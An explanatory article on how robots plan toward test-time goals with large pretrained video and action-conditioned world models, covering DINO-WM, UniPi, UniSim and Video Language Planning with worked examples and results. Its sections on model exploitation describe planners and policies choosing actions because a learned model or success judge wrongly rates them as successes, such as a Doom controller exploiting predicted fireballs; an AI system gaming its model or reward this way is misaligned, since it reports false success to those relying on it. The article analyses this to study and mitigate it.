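# Planning toward arbitrary goals with large pretrained video and action-conditioned world models

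## How a world model plans toward a goal given at test time

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations of an environment, or representations of them, from past ones. In robotics, it can take a camera image and a candidate arm movement and predict the scene after the movement, so a robot can try out actions without performing them. The prediction need not depend on a task. A model that correctly predicts how a cup slides when a gripper pushes it can help bring the cup to the left edge of the table, to the right edge, or next to the kettle, without retraining. A test-time goal is one that someone supplies after training, as a picture, a sentence or a score.

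The usual alternative to planning with a world model is a policy, a network that maps observations straight to actions. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *DINO-WM* that a policy must already contain a solution to every task when training ends, which is realistic only for tasks similar to those in its training data. With a world model, part of the work happens at test time, when a separate search procedure, the planner, searches for actions whose predicted outcome fits the goal. Since 2023, several groups have used large models pretrained on video, hoping that one model will cover many scenes as well as many goals. Some of this work trains policies before deployment instead of searching at test time. UniSim, for example, is a video simulator that serves as a shared training environment for many tasks.

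### What the model predicts

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) describes a world model in one-step form, as a model that takes the current observation and an action and gives a probability distribution over what comes next. A model that takes the action as an input is called action-conditioned. An ordinary video generator has no such input, so it continues a clip in some likely way, which does not show how the outcome would differ if the robot pushed left instead of right.

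In Zhang and colleagues' classification, an action can be a motor command, a camera move or other user control, a "latent action" that a network infers from unlabelled video, or a sentence. Motor commands suit control best because each prediction then concerns one specific command. An instruction such as "wipe the table" can guide a high-level plan but does not specify which joints move when.

The models also differ in what they output. Some predict pixels, which produces a video people can watch but takes a lot of compute and forces the model to account for lighting, texture and sensor noise that don't matter to the task. Others predict in a latent space, the space of numerical representations that an encoder makes of images. In DINO-WM, for example, a frozen, pretrained image encoder called DINOv2 turns each frame into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, with 384 numbers per patch. A predictor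 network of about 19 million parameters takes up to three past grids, together with the actions, and outputs the next grid. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted grid and the grid of the actual next frame. A decoder can turn grids back into pictures, but only for people to look at.

Zhou and colleagues tested this choice in two ways. They trained a diffusion model to predict the next image from the current image and action, and its long predictions drifted away from the true frames. They also trained DINO-WM's predictor partly on the error in its reconstructed images, and its success rate on Push-T, a simulated task in which a pusher moves a T-shaped block to a target position, fell from 92% to 80%. These are small models in simple simulations, so they provide little evidence about the large video generators that came later. The wider evidence in the survey *From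 Generation to Simulation* (2026) tends to agree with these results. It includes a probing study which found that latent states become informative about actions because the model is trained to predict rather than reconstruct.

*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) states that the usefulness of a latent prediction model depends on how well its abstraction captures the causal structure of the task. For example, if the encoder discards the position of a small screw, the planner cannot work out how to pick it up.

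### Planning as a search for the nearest predicted end

A world model does not act. To get behaviour out of it, the planner needs a way to rank possible action sequences, and the simplest is distance. The encoder turns the current image into a start state and the goal image into a goal state. For each candidate sequence the model predicts the state after the first action, takes that prediction as the input for the second action, and continues to the end. This chain of predictions is a rollout. The planner then computes

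cost = ‖ predicted final state − goal state ‖²

and prefers the sequence with the lowest cost.

In an invented example, a cup stands at 0 on a ruler. A gripper can push it right (positive numbers) or left (negative numbers), and a plan consists of two pushes. The cup's position in centimetres stands in for the latent state, and the model predicts that the cup moves exactly as far as the gripper pushes it. One goal photograph shows the cup at +6, and another shows it at −3.

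| Candidate | Push 1 | Push 2 | Predicted end | Cost, goal at +6 | Cost, goal at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| B | −2 | 1 | −1 | 49 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 49 |
| D | 0 | −3 | −3 | 81 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 64 |
| F | −1 | −1 | −2 | 64 | 1 |

The planner picks candidate E for the first photograph and candidate D for the second. The predicted outcomes are the same in both cases because the planner uses the goal only to compute the cost, so a new goal requires a new search but no new model. Zhou and colleagues show this with DINO-WM on Push-T and on a maze. In each, one model plans from the same starting image toward different goal images, though they trained a separate model for each environment. "Arbitrary goal" in this work means any reachable arrangement of a familiar environment, which is much narrower than any request a person might make of a robot.

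### Goals as images, text and learned scores

A goal image is precise and needs no further training, since the same encoder processes both the camera images and the goal. But somebody must have a picture of the finished state, and everything in it affects how plans are scored. If a goal photograph of a cup also shows a hand resting on the table, a plain distance to the goal penalises every plan that ends without the hand. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) describes prediction as only half of planning, with the cost function as the other half. According to the paper, in every deployed latent model, people wrote the cost function by hand after training.

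A goal given as text leaves irrelevant details open. For example, thousands of different final images would satisfy "Put the cup next to the kettle." But there is no obvious way to measure how far a predicted state is from a sentence. One option is to use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and can score how well a predicted frame matches the instruction. Another is to give the text to a video generator, which produces a video of a future in which the instruction is carried out.

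A learned score replaces the hand-written distance with one fitted to data. This helps when states that look similar are far apart, such as two points on either side of a maze wall that are close in the image but a long walk from each other. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes an encoder trained so that the distance between two states approximates how hard it is to get from one to the other. On its benchmark tasks, this gave better planning than standard prediction-based training, although the training method is known to be biased in environments with randomness.

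Any learned score also adds a possible source of error. In *StressDream* (2026), an optimiser adjusts the random noise fed into a video world model until a VLM gives the resulting video a high score. Sometimes the score rose while nothing meaningful changed in the video. VLMs trained on internet-scale data were much more robust to this than reward functions learned from scratch for one task, which is a practical reason to use general-purpose scorers when goals are open-ended.

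### The cross-entropy method and model predictive control

Six candidates are enough for a cup on a ruler, but a real arm has several continuous commands at each step and many steps per plan, so the planner cannot list every possible plan. Most of the latent planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats.

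The table above can serve as the first round, with the goal at +6. The planner draws each push in the six candidates from a bell curve centred on zero and keeps the best two candidates, C and E. Their first pushes average 3 and their second pushes average 1.5, and these averages become the new centres. The spread also shrinks, because C and E differ less than the original six did. In the second round, the planner draws six new candidates around these centres. Say the best two are now (3.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 3), with predicted ends at 6 and 5.5. Their average is (3, 2.75), which the model predicts will leave the cup at 5.75. After a fixed number of rounds, the planner returns the current average as its plan.

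Real planners run larger searches, but the procedure is no more complicated. The planner in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) scores 300 candidate sequences per round, keeps the best 30 and runs 30 rounds, for a total of 9,000 rollouts per plan. Each sequence has five actions, and the agent repeats each action for five environment steps. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller search, with 100 candidates and 10 rounds, took 53 seconds on a single graphics card.

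They also tried gradient descent, which computes how a small change to each action would alter the cost and adjusts the actions to reduce it. This uses the model more efficiently in principle, but it solved 22% of their maze problems, compared with 80% for CEM, and 28% of Push-T problems, compared with 86%.

A plan found by CEM can fail because the model is slightly inaccurate. Suppose the table is rougher than the model predicts, and the cup moves only five-sixths as far as the gripper pushes. If the gripper makes both planned pushes with no new observation between them, the cup stops at about 4.8 cm, more than a centimetre short of the goal. Model predictive control (MPC) deals with this by planning several steps ahead, executing only the first part of the plan, then observing and planning again. After the first push of 3 cm, the camera shows the cup at 2.5 cm instead of 3. The next search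 starts from 2.5 cm, so the model's errors don't accumulate unnoticed, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

In the DINO-WM experiments, replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in the maze and from 74% to 96% on Wall, a task in which the agent must find the door between two rooms. The gain on Push-T was smaller, from 86% to 90%. V-JEPA 2-AC, which moves a robot arm toward a goal image, uses the same loop of CEM inside MPC. Replanning can't help if the first action leaves the situation unrecoverable, such as by pushing a cup off a table.

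### Generating a video of success

A system can also use a predictive model to plan by starting from the goal, instead of proposing actions and predicting their results. It generates a video in which the goal is achieved, then works out which actions would produce it using an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers which action led from one observation or state to the next.

Du, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the standard example, UniPi, in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*. A diffusion model receives the current camera image and a sentence describing the task, and it generates a short video of the task being done. It first produces a few widely spaced frames and then fills in the rest. A small inverse-dynamics model infers the action between each pair of neighbouring frames. UniPi is appealing largely because the two parts train separately. The video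 generator can learn from internet clips without recorded motor commands, and the inverse-dynamics model needs only a modest set of robot data, which can come from a simulator.

When Du and colleagues took a trained text-to-video model and only forced the first frame to match the camera image, later frames drifted to a different scene. To keep the video tied to the actual scene, they had to train the generator with the first frame as an input and give it the observed image again alongside every frame it produced. On simulated block-arranging tasks, the system then completed 60% of placement instructions not seen in training and 46% of unseen instructions about spatial relations, compared with 13% and 10% for the best competing methods.

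UniPi does not search over actions. Its generator produces a future that looks like success because the training videos showed success, and the robot in these experiments followed the resulting actions to the end without replanning, to save computation. If the video shows something impossible, such as a cup floating to a shelf, later steps may not catch the error, because the inverse-dynamics model outputs something for any pair of frames. According to Zhang and colleagues, the main weakness of the approach is that errors in the generated frames carry over into the actions. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) likewise states that a predicted video is not by itself an executable plan.

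The video model in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) can predict how objects will respond to a robot's motion, so a planner can compare several action sequences and execute the best. It can also take a desired object motion and generate the robot motion that would cause it. For this second use, the video model needed no demonstrations of the task, but the inverse-dynamics model needed 100.

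### Training a policy inside the model

In a third use of world models, the model replaces the environment while a policy learns. The policy acts, the model predicts the consequences, a reward function scores them, and the policy improves over very many of these imagined episodes. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a controller this way for a simple video game. Dreamer 4, a large recent example from *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. It learned only from recordings and practice inside its own model.

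Training in imagination optimises a policy before deployment for the tasks that the reward describes, so a new goal generally requires more training. The finished policy acts quickly because it doesn't have to search over thousands of rollouts. This approach matters for test-time planning mainly because both are vulnerable to the world model's false predictions. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how these predictions bias the rewards that a robot policy receives inside the model, so that the policy learns from successes that would not have occurred.

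### Model exploitation

A planner needs its model to be accurate about the plans it chooses, but choosing makes this less likely because it favours plans that the model overrates. Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses a plan because of such an error rather than because the plan is good.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 candidate in 200 is a bad plan that the model predicts will succeed. Such a model is accurate by most standards, but a search over 20 independently drawn candidates has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰) of including at least one of these bad plans. With the same model, a search over 1,000 candidates has about a 99% chance.

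The planner compares only predicted costs, so a bad plan does no harm as long as some sound plan has a lower predicted cost. According to *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026), some candidates score well because they are good and others only because the model underestimates their cost, and a longer search gives the planner more chances to keep the underestimated ones. The paper calls a plan "adversarial" if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails when the agent carries it out, and it measures such plans in DINO-WM and a second latent model, LeWM. CEM can make bad plans more common than the simple calculation suggests. On average, one or two of 300 candidates would be bad. If they rank among the best 30, they pull the centre of the next round toward themselves, and more than 1 in 200 of that round's candidates are then bad.

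Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, put this into a formula. They write

predicted cost = true cost − optimism

where optimism is the amount by which the model underestimates the cost. A planner that lowers the predicted cost can do so by lowering the true cost or by raising the optimism, and from the inside it cannot distinguish the two. They followed a gradient-based planner through 90 steps of optimisation in a simulated maze and executed its plan at several points along the way. In the first 10 steps the true error fell from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps it stood at 23.4, slightly worse, while optimism had nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. So early search did useful work, and most of the later search went into finding the model's mistakes.

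The formula also shows which errors are harmless. If the model underestimates every candidate plan by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and the planner still picks the right plan. Errors that differ between candidates can change the ranking, so average prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model will work for planning.

Discussions of "hallucinating" world models tend to conflate errors in prediction with the selection of those errors during planning. A prediction can be physically implausible, as when a cup vanishes from in front of the gripper and reappears at the goal. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), reports that video models produce objects that appear, disappear or deform in ways that violate physics. A prediction can also be plausible but wrong. *Rollback* (2026) gives the example of a block that stays upright when it should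 topple, which a person watching the predicted video would have no reason to question.

A planner exploits a world model's prediction error when it selects a plan because of that error. If a vase in the background disappears in every rollout, the prediction is absurd but doesn't affect which plan is selected. If a block wrongly stays upright in the one rollout that reaches the goal, the planner selects that plan and the robot knocks the block over. A filter that rejects impossible-looking videos would detect the vase error but not the block error, because a block staying upright looks plausible.

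Researchers knew that controllers could exploit a world model's errors well before anyone planned with large pretrained models. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a predicted version of the game Doom, and it learned to move in ways that kept the predicted monsters from firing. When the model's randomness was close to zero, the controller survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 that random play lasts. More randomness made exploits harder to find, and the best controller lasted 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game.

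Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, showed the same effect in planning itself. They trained a small network to predict the behaviour of a simulated chemical reactor, then used a gradient-based planner to try to raise the production rate from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour. The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. Under this plan, the simulated reactor behaved very differently from the network's prediction, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit of 300 kilopascals. They compare such planning to an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model, and note that a more efficient optimiser is more likely to produce plans that exploit the model's errors.

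Their remedy was to penalise unfamiliar plans. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, on the same data as the model, so that its error is large for situations and actions far from that data. The planner then has to find a plan that has a good predicted outcome and is well covered by the training data. They tested this on Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, using a model that already combined several networks to guard against errors. Without the penalty, the gradient-based planner failed completely, and its actions drove the simulator into unstable states. With the penalty, it achieved an average return of 12,796, against 10,955 for plain CEM, though results varied by more than 2,500 either way. The penalty made no noticeable difference in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task with a much simpler action space, where the model was accurate after a few episodes and the planner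 stayed within the training data.

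## UniSim, a video simulator shared across tasks

The world models in these early exploitation studies each covered one game or one machine. UniSim was an early attempt to cover many kinds of scene with one large video model. *Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that takes an image and an action, such as a motor command or the instruction "open the drawer", and generates a video of the result. "UniSim" is short for "universal simulator". Yang, Du and colleagues use "universal" to mean that every kind of action goes through the same interface, not that the model can simulate everything.

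The paper came out in October 2023 and won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, according to its project page, *UniSim* (2024). The survey *World Models* (2026) places it in a line of diffusion-based simulators that also includes OpenAI's Sora and Cosmos, which NVIDIA trained on 20 million hours of video. The Genie models, which generate worlds an agent can act in, date from the same period. Other groups have since trained robot policies inside generated video and measured their success rates on real robots, which Yang and colleagues did not do.

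### One format for different kinds of data

No single dataset had everything the simulator needed. Captioned internet images show a wide range of objects but no motion, while robot recordings include exact motor commands but are scarce. Yang and colleagues converted all the datasets into pairs of an action and the video that follows. An image became a one-frame video, with its caption, such as "a person walking", as the action. For 3D scans of building interiors, they cut separate views out of each panorama and turned the change in camera position into an action such as "turn left".

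| Data | Approximate number of examples | Share of the training mix | What serves as the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioned internet images | 800 million | 10% | Caption |
| Internet video | 13 million | 5% | Text, where available |
| Video of human activities | 3.7 million | 35% | Activity label, as text |
| Panoramic indoor scans | 3.5 million | 10% | Camera movement |
| Real robot recordings | 645,000 | 25% | Task description, plus motor commands where available |
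| Recordings from other simulators | 161,000 | 15% | Text, plus motor commands where available |

T5, a pretrained language model, converts the text into numbers. Motor commands are already numbers, so UniSim scales them, sorts them into 4,096 bins and attaches them to the text. The same input can therefore specify either an instruction such as "move the blue cube to the right" or a movement of a few centimetres along the table.

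The shares are far from proportional to dataset size. One set of 710 simulated navigation clips has the same 10% share as the 800 million images, so training used each clip about a million times as often as each image. Yang and colleagues chose the shares without careful tuning. They found that adding the dataset's name to the action improved the videos for small datasets but made the model generalise worse to other domains.

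Training on the full data mixture improved video quality as measured by FVD, a distance between generated and real videos for which lower is better. The full mixture scored 211, compared with 220 for internet data alone and 308 without internet data. A version trained on only one robot dataset failed in half of its long simulations.

### Predicting the next frames

UniSim is a video diffusion model with 5.6 billion parameters, which took 20 days to train on 512 of Google's TPU-v3 chips. It learns the distribution

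p(next frames | recent frames, action)

and samples from it by starting with random noise and removing the noise in 256 steps. Each pass produces 16 frames. To tie them to the scene, the model receives the last four frames of the previous segment alongside the noise. With only one past frame, FVD was 316 instead of 211, and going beyond four brought no further gain in this test. A longer rollout feeds each finished segment back in as the history for the next action.

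A video model can produce a likely continuation while largely ignoring the action. To counter this, Yang and colleagues used classifier-free guidance, in which the network estimates the noise once with the action and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = (1 + η) × estimate with action − η × estimate without action

A larger η makes the video follow the action more strongly. It doesn't make the predicted consequence any more accurate.

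The base network generates video at 24 by 40 pixels, and two more networks enlarge it to 192 by 320. If a table 60 cm wide fills the frame, one pixel of the base video covers 1.5 cm, which is coarse for deciding whether an arm touches a block or just misses it. Sampling is also slow for a planner. A search with 9,000 rollouts, the number used by one of the latent planners described earlier, would need 2.3 million denoising steps even if each rollout lasted a single segment.

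### One simulator for any reward function

Yang and colleagues state that the simulator stays the same across tasks and works with any reward function, which can be learned separately. They name planning and reinforcement learning as ways to use the two together. The cup example also separates the simulator from the reward function.

In practice, the reward has to be computable from video frames, because UniSim outputs only pixels. A conventional simulator can also report a block's exact position or the force on a gripper. Lacking such access is still typical of the field. *From Generation to Simulation* found that only 6 of 163 papers presenting a world model offered a way to query objects' states or physical parameters while the model runs.

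The experiments test only a small part of the claim. Both robot experiments use Language Table, where an arm pushes coloured blocks around a tabletop, and only one uses a reward function. In both, UniSim mainly supplies experience for training a policy, and neither uses a planner to compare candidate action sequences at test time.

### Rearranging blocks

The first policy receives an image of the table and a goal image with several blocks in new places, and it has to produce a series of instructions that gets from one to the other. Existing recordings were too short to teach this, since a typical one moves a single block. Yang and colleagues used UniSim to generate 10,000 longer trajectories, each simulating three to five scripted instructions in a row. They then labelled the last frame of each trajectory as its goal, a method called hindsight relabelling. This made the instructions a correct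 example of how to reach that goal, provided that UniSim had predicted their effects correctly. The team trained PaLM-E, a VLM with 12 billion parameters, on these examples.

For the test, they moved the goal positions of three or four blocks and let the policy give five instructions. UniSim generated a short video for each instruction and an inverse-dynamics model turned the video into arm movements, as in UniPi. The score was the reduction in distance to the goal:

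(distance at start − distance at end) / distance at start

A score of 1 means every block reached its place, and 0 means no progress. The policy trained on UniSim's trajectories scored 0.34 on the blocks that had to move, compared with 0.11 for a policy trained on the original short recordings. Over all blocks, the scores were 0.34 and 0.07.

The researchers measured these distances using the true block positions in a separate, conventional simulator, so a policy that had learned from false predictions would have scored worse. But there were only five evaluation runs, with standard errors of 0.11 to 0.13, so the gaps are only about 1.3 and 1.6 times their own standard errors. Even the better policy covered only about a third of the distance. The comparison policy had also never trained on goals several moves away, so some of the gain may come from practice with such goals.

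### Reinforcement learning inside UniSim

In the second experiment, the policy controls the arm directly. Yang and colleagues started from PaLI, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, and trained it on demonstrations to output small arm movements from an image and a task description. They also trained it to predict how many steps remained until the task was complete, and a frozen copy of this model supplied the reward:

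reward = 0.05 × (predicted steps remaining before the action − predicted steps remaining after it)

If an action reduced the estimate from 30 steps to 28, the policy earned 0.1. The policy acted in UniSim for up to 100 steps per episode. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, made actions more likely when high rewards followed them.

On 48 tasks, reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained policy's success rate from 0.58 to 0.81. On pointing tasks such as "point to blue block", which had few demonstrations, the rate rose from 0.12 to 0.71. The researchers then ran the policy on a real robot without further training and showed examples of it succeeding, such as moving a blue cube to a green circle.

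This reward depends only on how close to finished the task looks in the predicted frames. Suppose a block is 20 steps from its target. A steady push earns 0.05 at each step, for a discounted total of 0.44 with Yang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9 per step. If the block teleports to the target in the next predicted frame, and the reward model scores that frame as finished, the policy earns 1.0 at once. Training would therefore make any action that tends to trigger such an error more likely. Yang and colleagues report no case of this, but their evaluation was poorly suited to finding one.

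### Scoring a policy in the model that trained it

Yang and colleagues obtained the success rates of 0.81 and 0.71 by watching rollouts that UniSim had generated. If the policy had learned to rely on a simulator error, the same error would have appeared in the test and counted as a success. A person watching could easily overlook a plausible-looking error, such as a block that slides after a push that would have missed it. The real-robot runs show that some behaviour transfers, but without a count of attempts and failures, readers can't tell whether the policy succeeds on the robot 80% of the time or 40%. The pointing result is perhaps the more reliable of the two, because the simulator has to predict the arm's motion but very little contact.

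The gap between the two kinds of score can be large. In *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), some policies for a simple simulated pendulum earned a high reward in the learned model and close to zero in the true environment. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that the hardest test of a learned simulator is whether a policy trained in it can exploit it.

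The real-robot scores come from a later paper, *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026), co-written by UniSim's lead author. *World-Gymnast* trained a policy in a video world model, using GPT-4o to judge whether each generated rollout succeeded, and then tested it on a physical arm with 50 attempts per task. The table compares this policy's success rates with those of the original imitation-trained policy and of a policy trained in a conventional simulator.

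| Task on the real robot | Imitation only | Trained in conventional simulator | Trained in video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

These gains are real, and the video model was not trained on these four tasks. Any errors the policy learned to exploit did not cancel the benefit. Sharma and colleagues still warn that policies may exploit hallucinated physics.

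In an example from *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the world model predicts a successful grasp, but the real gripper comes away empty. *WoVR* starts some rollouts close to the difficult moments of a task, so that fewer errors build up beforehand, and retrains the world model on recordings of the improved policy. On a Franka arm, average success rose from 51% to 80%, while an earlier method without these safeguards reached 65%. On a less precise arm, it rose from 16% to 29%, while the earlier method reached 19%. The earlier method also used a different video model, so the safeguards may not account for the whole difference.

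*HaWMPO* instead reduces the reward for suspicious predictions. A separate network gives each generated clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the reward by 1 − αH. With α at 0.3, a clip that scores 0.5 keeps 85% of its reward. On two real-robot tasks, the resulting policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts and the original policy in 27, a small difference for so few attempts.

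Training data is one cause of false successes. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the optimism of robot world models to datasets made up mostly of successful demonstrations, and they fine-tune their model on real attempts that include failures. The judge of success can add its own bias. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a classifier overestimated the success rate even on videos from a conventional simulator, putting it at 58.4% when it was really 55.2%.

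An easier check is to train a policy in the learned model and score it in an independent simulator. In *PrimeSim* (2026), this training raised the success rate from 61.7% to 73.2%, close to the world model's own estimates of 60.1% and 71.9%. But training lasted only 200 steps, which gave the policy little time to learn to exploit the model's errors. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) ran the same kind of check on seven world models and two tasks. Every resulting policy beat the one trained by imitation, but policies trained in the scoring simulator itself still did better.

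### Reported failures and their effect on a planner

Yang and colleagues list four limitations of UniSim as a simulator, each of which would cause a different problem for a planner.

UniSim hallucinates when an action makes no sense in the scene. When a tabletop robot's instruction was "wash hands", the generated video showed the table turning into a sink, or the camera turning away until a sink came into view. The model has no way to output that an action is impossible. This is especially dangerous when actions are sentences, because a sentence can name the desired result. A planner searching for a future that contains a sink would rank "wash hands" highly, because the model generates the sink instead of predicting what the robot could do. Stronger guidance would probably make this worse. Video Language Planning, which searches over generated videos, faces the same risk.

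UniSim can also lose objects that are out of view. An apple put in a drawer can vanish when the drawer reopens if the four past frames the model conditions on don't show it going in, although in one demonstration an orange and a can stayed in their drawers over a chain of eight instructions. When the apple vanishes in simulation, a planner would reject a sound plan to store it and fetch it later. If the goal is an empty drawer, the planner could also choose to close and reopen the drawer, because in simulation that appears to empty it. Replanning would not reliably help, because the planner could choose the same actions again even after the camera showed the apple still there. Later models retain more information about hidden objects. In one *PrimeSim* rollout, a shoe hidden behind the robot's hand reappears in the same place and at the same angle.

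UniSim transfers poorly to unseen robots, since most of its robot data came from four types of robot. With an unfamiliar arm, the model might predict that the gripper reaches a cup when the real arm is too short. The planner receives no signal that the training data barely cover such an arm. *PrimeSim*, trained on 30,110 hours of demonstrations from 22 robot platforms, still needed 100 to 200 further training steps on each of three new platforms before its videos followed the commands.

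Finally, some differences between actions are not visible. A gripper that holds a cup gently can look the same on camera as one that squeezes it hard, so the model may predict the same video for both. The planner then has no basis for choosing between them, even if the gentle grip would let the cup slip during the lift and the hard one would crack it. *ProWorld* (2026) predicts the robot's body state together with the video, which gives a policy more than images to act on. But a planner can distinguish the two grips only if the predicted state includes something that differs between them, such as the force at the fingers.

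## Video Language Planning, a search over generated videos

The UniSim team named planning as a use for their simulator but did not try it. In the same month, October 2023, an overlapping team published *Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which describes VLP, a planner that searches over generated videos. Given a camera image and a goal in words, such as putting all the blocks on a table in a line, VLP looks for a chain of short generated videos that ends with the goal achieved. It was an early explicit search over a large video model, and the paper reported that the search could exploit the model's mistakes. Mei and colleagues still list the general approach, in which one model proposes actions and a scorer ranks the predicted results, among the current ways to plan with video models.

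### UniPi's single video

VLP's predecessor, UniPi, generates one video from the full instruction and does not search. Besides the block-arranging tests described earlier, Du and colleagues trained UniPi on ten simulated tasks and tested it on three others. Its success rates on those three were 52%, 76% and 46%, compared with 15%, 22% and 11% for the best competing method on each task.

UniPi was also fine-tuned on several thousand clips of a real robot. Based on the last frame of each generated video, a classifier rated the task complete in 77% of videos with internet pretraining and 73% without. No robot carried out the generated plans, so these figures describe only the videos. The UniPi paper already warned that the model might invent objects or movements when part of a scene is out of view.

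Generating a single video works poorly for a task with many separate moves, because every move has to come out right in one generation. Video Language Planning trained a UniPi model on long instructions for Language Table, the block-pushing environment also used with UniSim, and only 2% to 4% of the model's simulated videos showed the goal being reached.

### How the search works

VLP builds a long plan out of short clips. First, a VLM looks at the current image and the goal and proposes the next action in words, such as "push the blue cube to the centre". A video model takes the image and this sentence and generates 16 frames of what happens. Its design is the same as UniPi's, but it trains on short clips, so it never has to picture the whole task at once. The VLM then looks at the last frame of each clip and estimates how many steps remain until the goal:

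score = −(estimated steps remaining)

One VLM, PaLM-E, does both jobs. To teach it scoring, Du and colleagues gave it frames from recordings of successful long tasks and trained it to predict how many steps of the recording were left.

The planner extends several plans in parallel. In each round, it samples a few text actions for each plan, generates a few videos of each action, and appends the video with the best score to the plan. The last frame of that video becomes the plan's starting image for the next round. Every five rounds, the planner replaces the plan with the worst score with a copy of the best one. After the last round, it returns the plan with the best score.

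In an invented example, the goal is a line of blocks, and one plan currently ends in a frame an estimated 120 steps from the goal. The VLM proposes two actions, and the video model generates two clips of each.

| Text action | Clip | What the clip shows | Steps remaining | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the blue cube to the centre | 1 | The cube moves into place | 106 | 14 |
| Push the blue cube to the centre | 2 | The arm brushes past the cube | 118 | 2 |
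| Push the red star to the centre | 3 | The star moves most of the way | 109 | 11 |
| Push the red star to the centre | 4 | The star pushes a finished block out of line | 131 | −11 |

The planner appends clip 1. VLP generates several clips from the same sentence because a sentence like "Push the red star to the centre" doesn't specify a path. Clips 3 and 4 in the table are both possible results. By choosing a clip, the planner chooses both which action to take and how to carry it out.

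At the full setting, the planner runs two plans for 16 rounds, with four actions per round and four clips per action. One 256-frame plan therefore requires 2 × 4 × 4 × 16 = 512 clips and about 30 minutes. Unlike CEM, the search never revises a clip it has already appended.

Searching over text alone would take much less compute. For the conference version of *Video Language Planning*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2024) had language models predict in text how the tabletop would change, but the models missed collisions and mixed up objects. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this result may not hold for current ones.

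The finished plan contains images but no motor commands. To follow it, the robot uses a goal-conditioned policy, a network that takes the current camera image and a target image and outputs a command that moves toward the target. In simulation, the policy issues four commands for each of the 16 frames in the first clip, then the planner replans from a new camera image. When grouping blocks by colour, this method succeeded in 92% of runs. Success was 80% when an inverse-dynamics model replaced the policy, and 66% when the policy aimed only for the last frame of each clip.

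### Results with more search

To measure how much the search contributes, Du and colleagues varied its size on the line task. They generated 50 video plans per setting and judged by eye whether each one reached the goal.

| Parallel plans | Text actions per round | Clips per action | Clips per round | Video plans that make a line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
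| 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 22% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 56% |

The largest gain came with the second plan, which doubled the number of clips and gave the planner an alternative when one plan went wrong.

These percentages describe videos. To measure the robot's performance, Du and colleagues ran 50 simulated trials per task, of up to 1,500 time steps each, and used the simulator's record of every block's position. The table shows these results beside the accuracy of the video plans in the same simulated environment. The last column gives the best result among four other methods: UniPi, PaLM-E planning in text only, and two policies, LAVA and RT-2, trained to map images and long instructions directly to actions.

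| Task | Video plans, VLP without the scorer | Video plans, full VLP | Executed, full VLP | Executed, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all blocks to one area | 10% | 58% | 64% | 22% (LAVA) |
| Group blocks by colour | 42% | 98% | 92% | 26% (RT-2) |
| Make a line | 8% | 66% | 16% | 4% (UniPi) |

VLP's lead is large on the first two tasks. The evidence is weaker on the line task, where the lead is 8 successes in 50 against 2. Du and colleagues also show VLP working on a real block-pushing robot and a mobile arm, but give no success rates for either.

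The success rates on the line task, 66% for video plans and 16% in execution, come from quite different procedures, so the drop between them is not a reliable measure of how many plans worked only because the video model was wrong. The video plans were 16 clips long, while during execution the planner looked only two clips ahead and replanned after each one, or about 23 times in a full trial. People judged the videos by eye and counted a success if any frame met the goal, whereas the simulator applied a numerical tolerance. That tolerance was strictest for the line, where blocks had to be within 0.05 units of the centre of the board, compared with 0.1 units between blocks of the same colour in the grouping task. On the task of moving blocks to one area, execution did slightly better than the video plans. If plans that exploited the video model's errors explained most of the gap on the line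 task, some sign of this should appear there too.

Du and colleagues also ran a better test on the line task, checking whether more search helped or hurt once the robot acted.

| Candidates per round | Clips ahead | Parallel plans | Lines completed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 48.9 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 53.3 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 8% | 58.1 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 16% | 65.0 |

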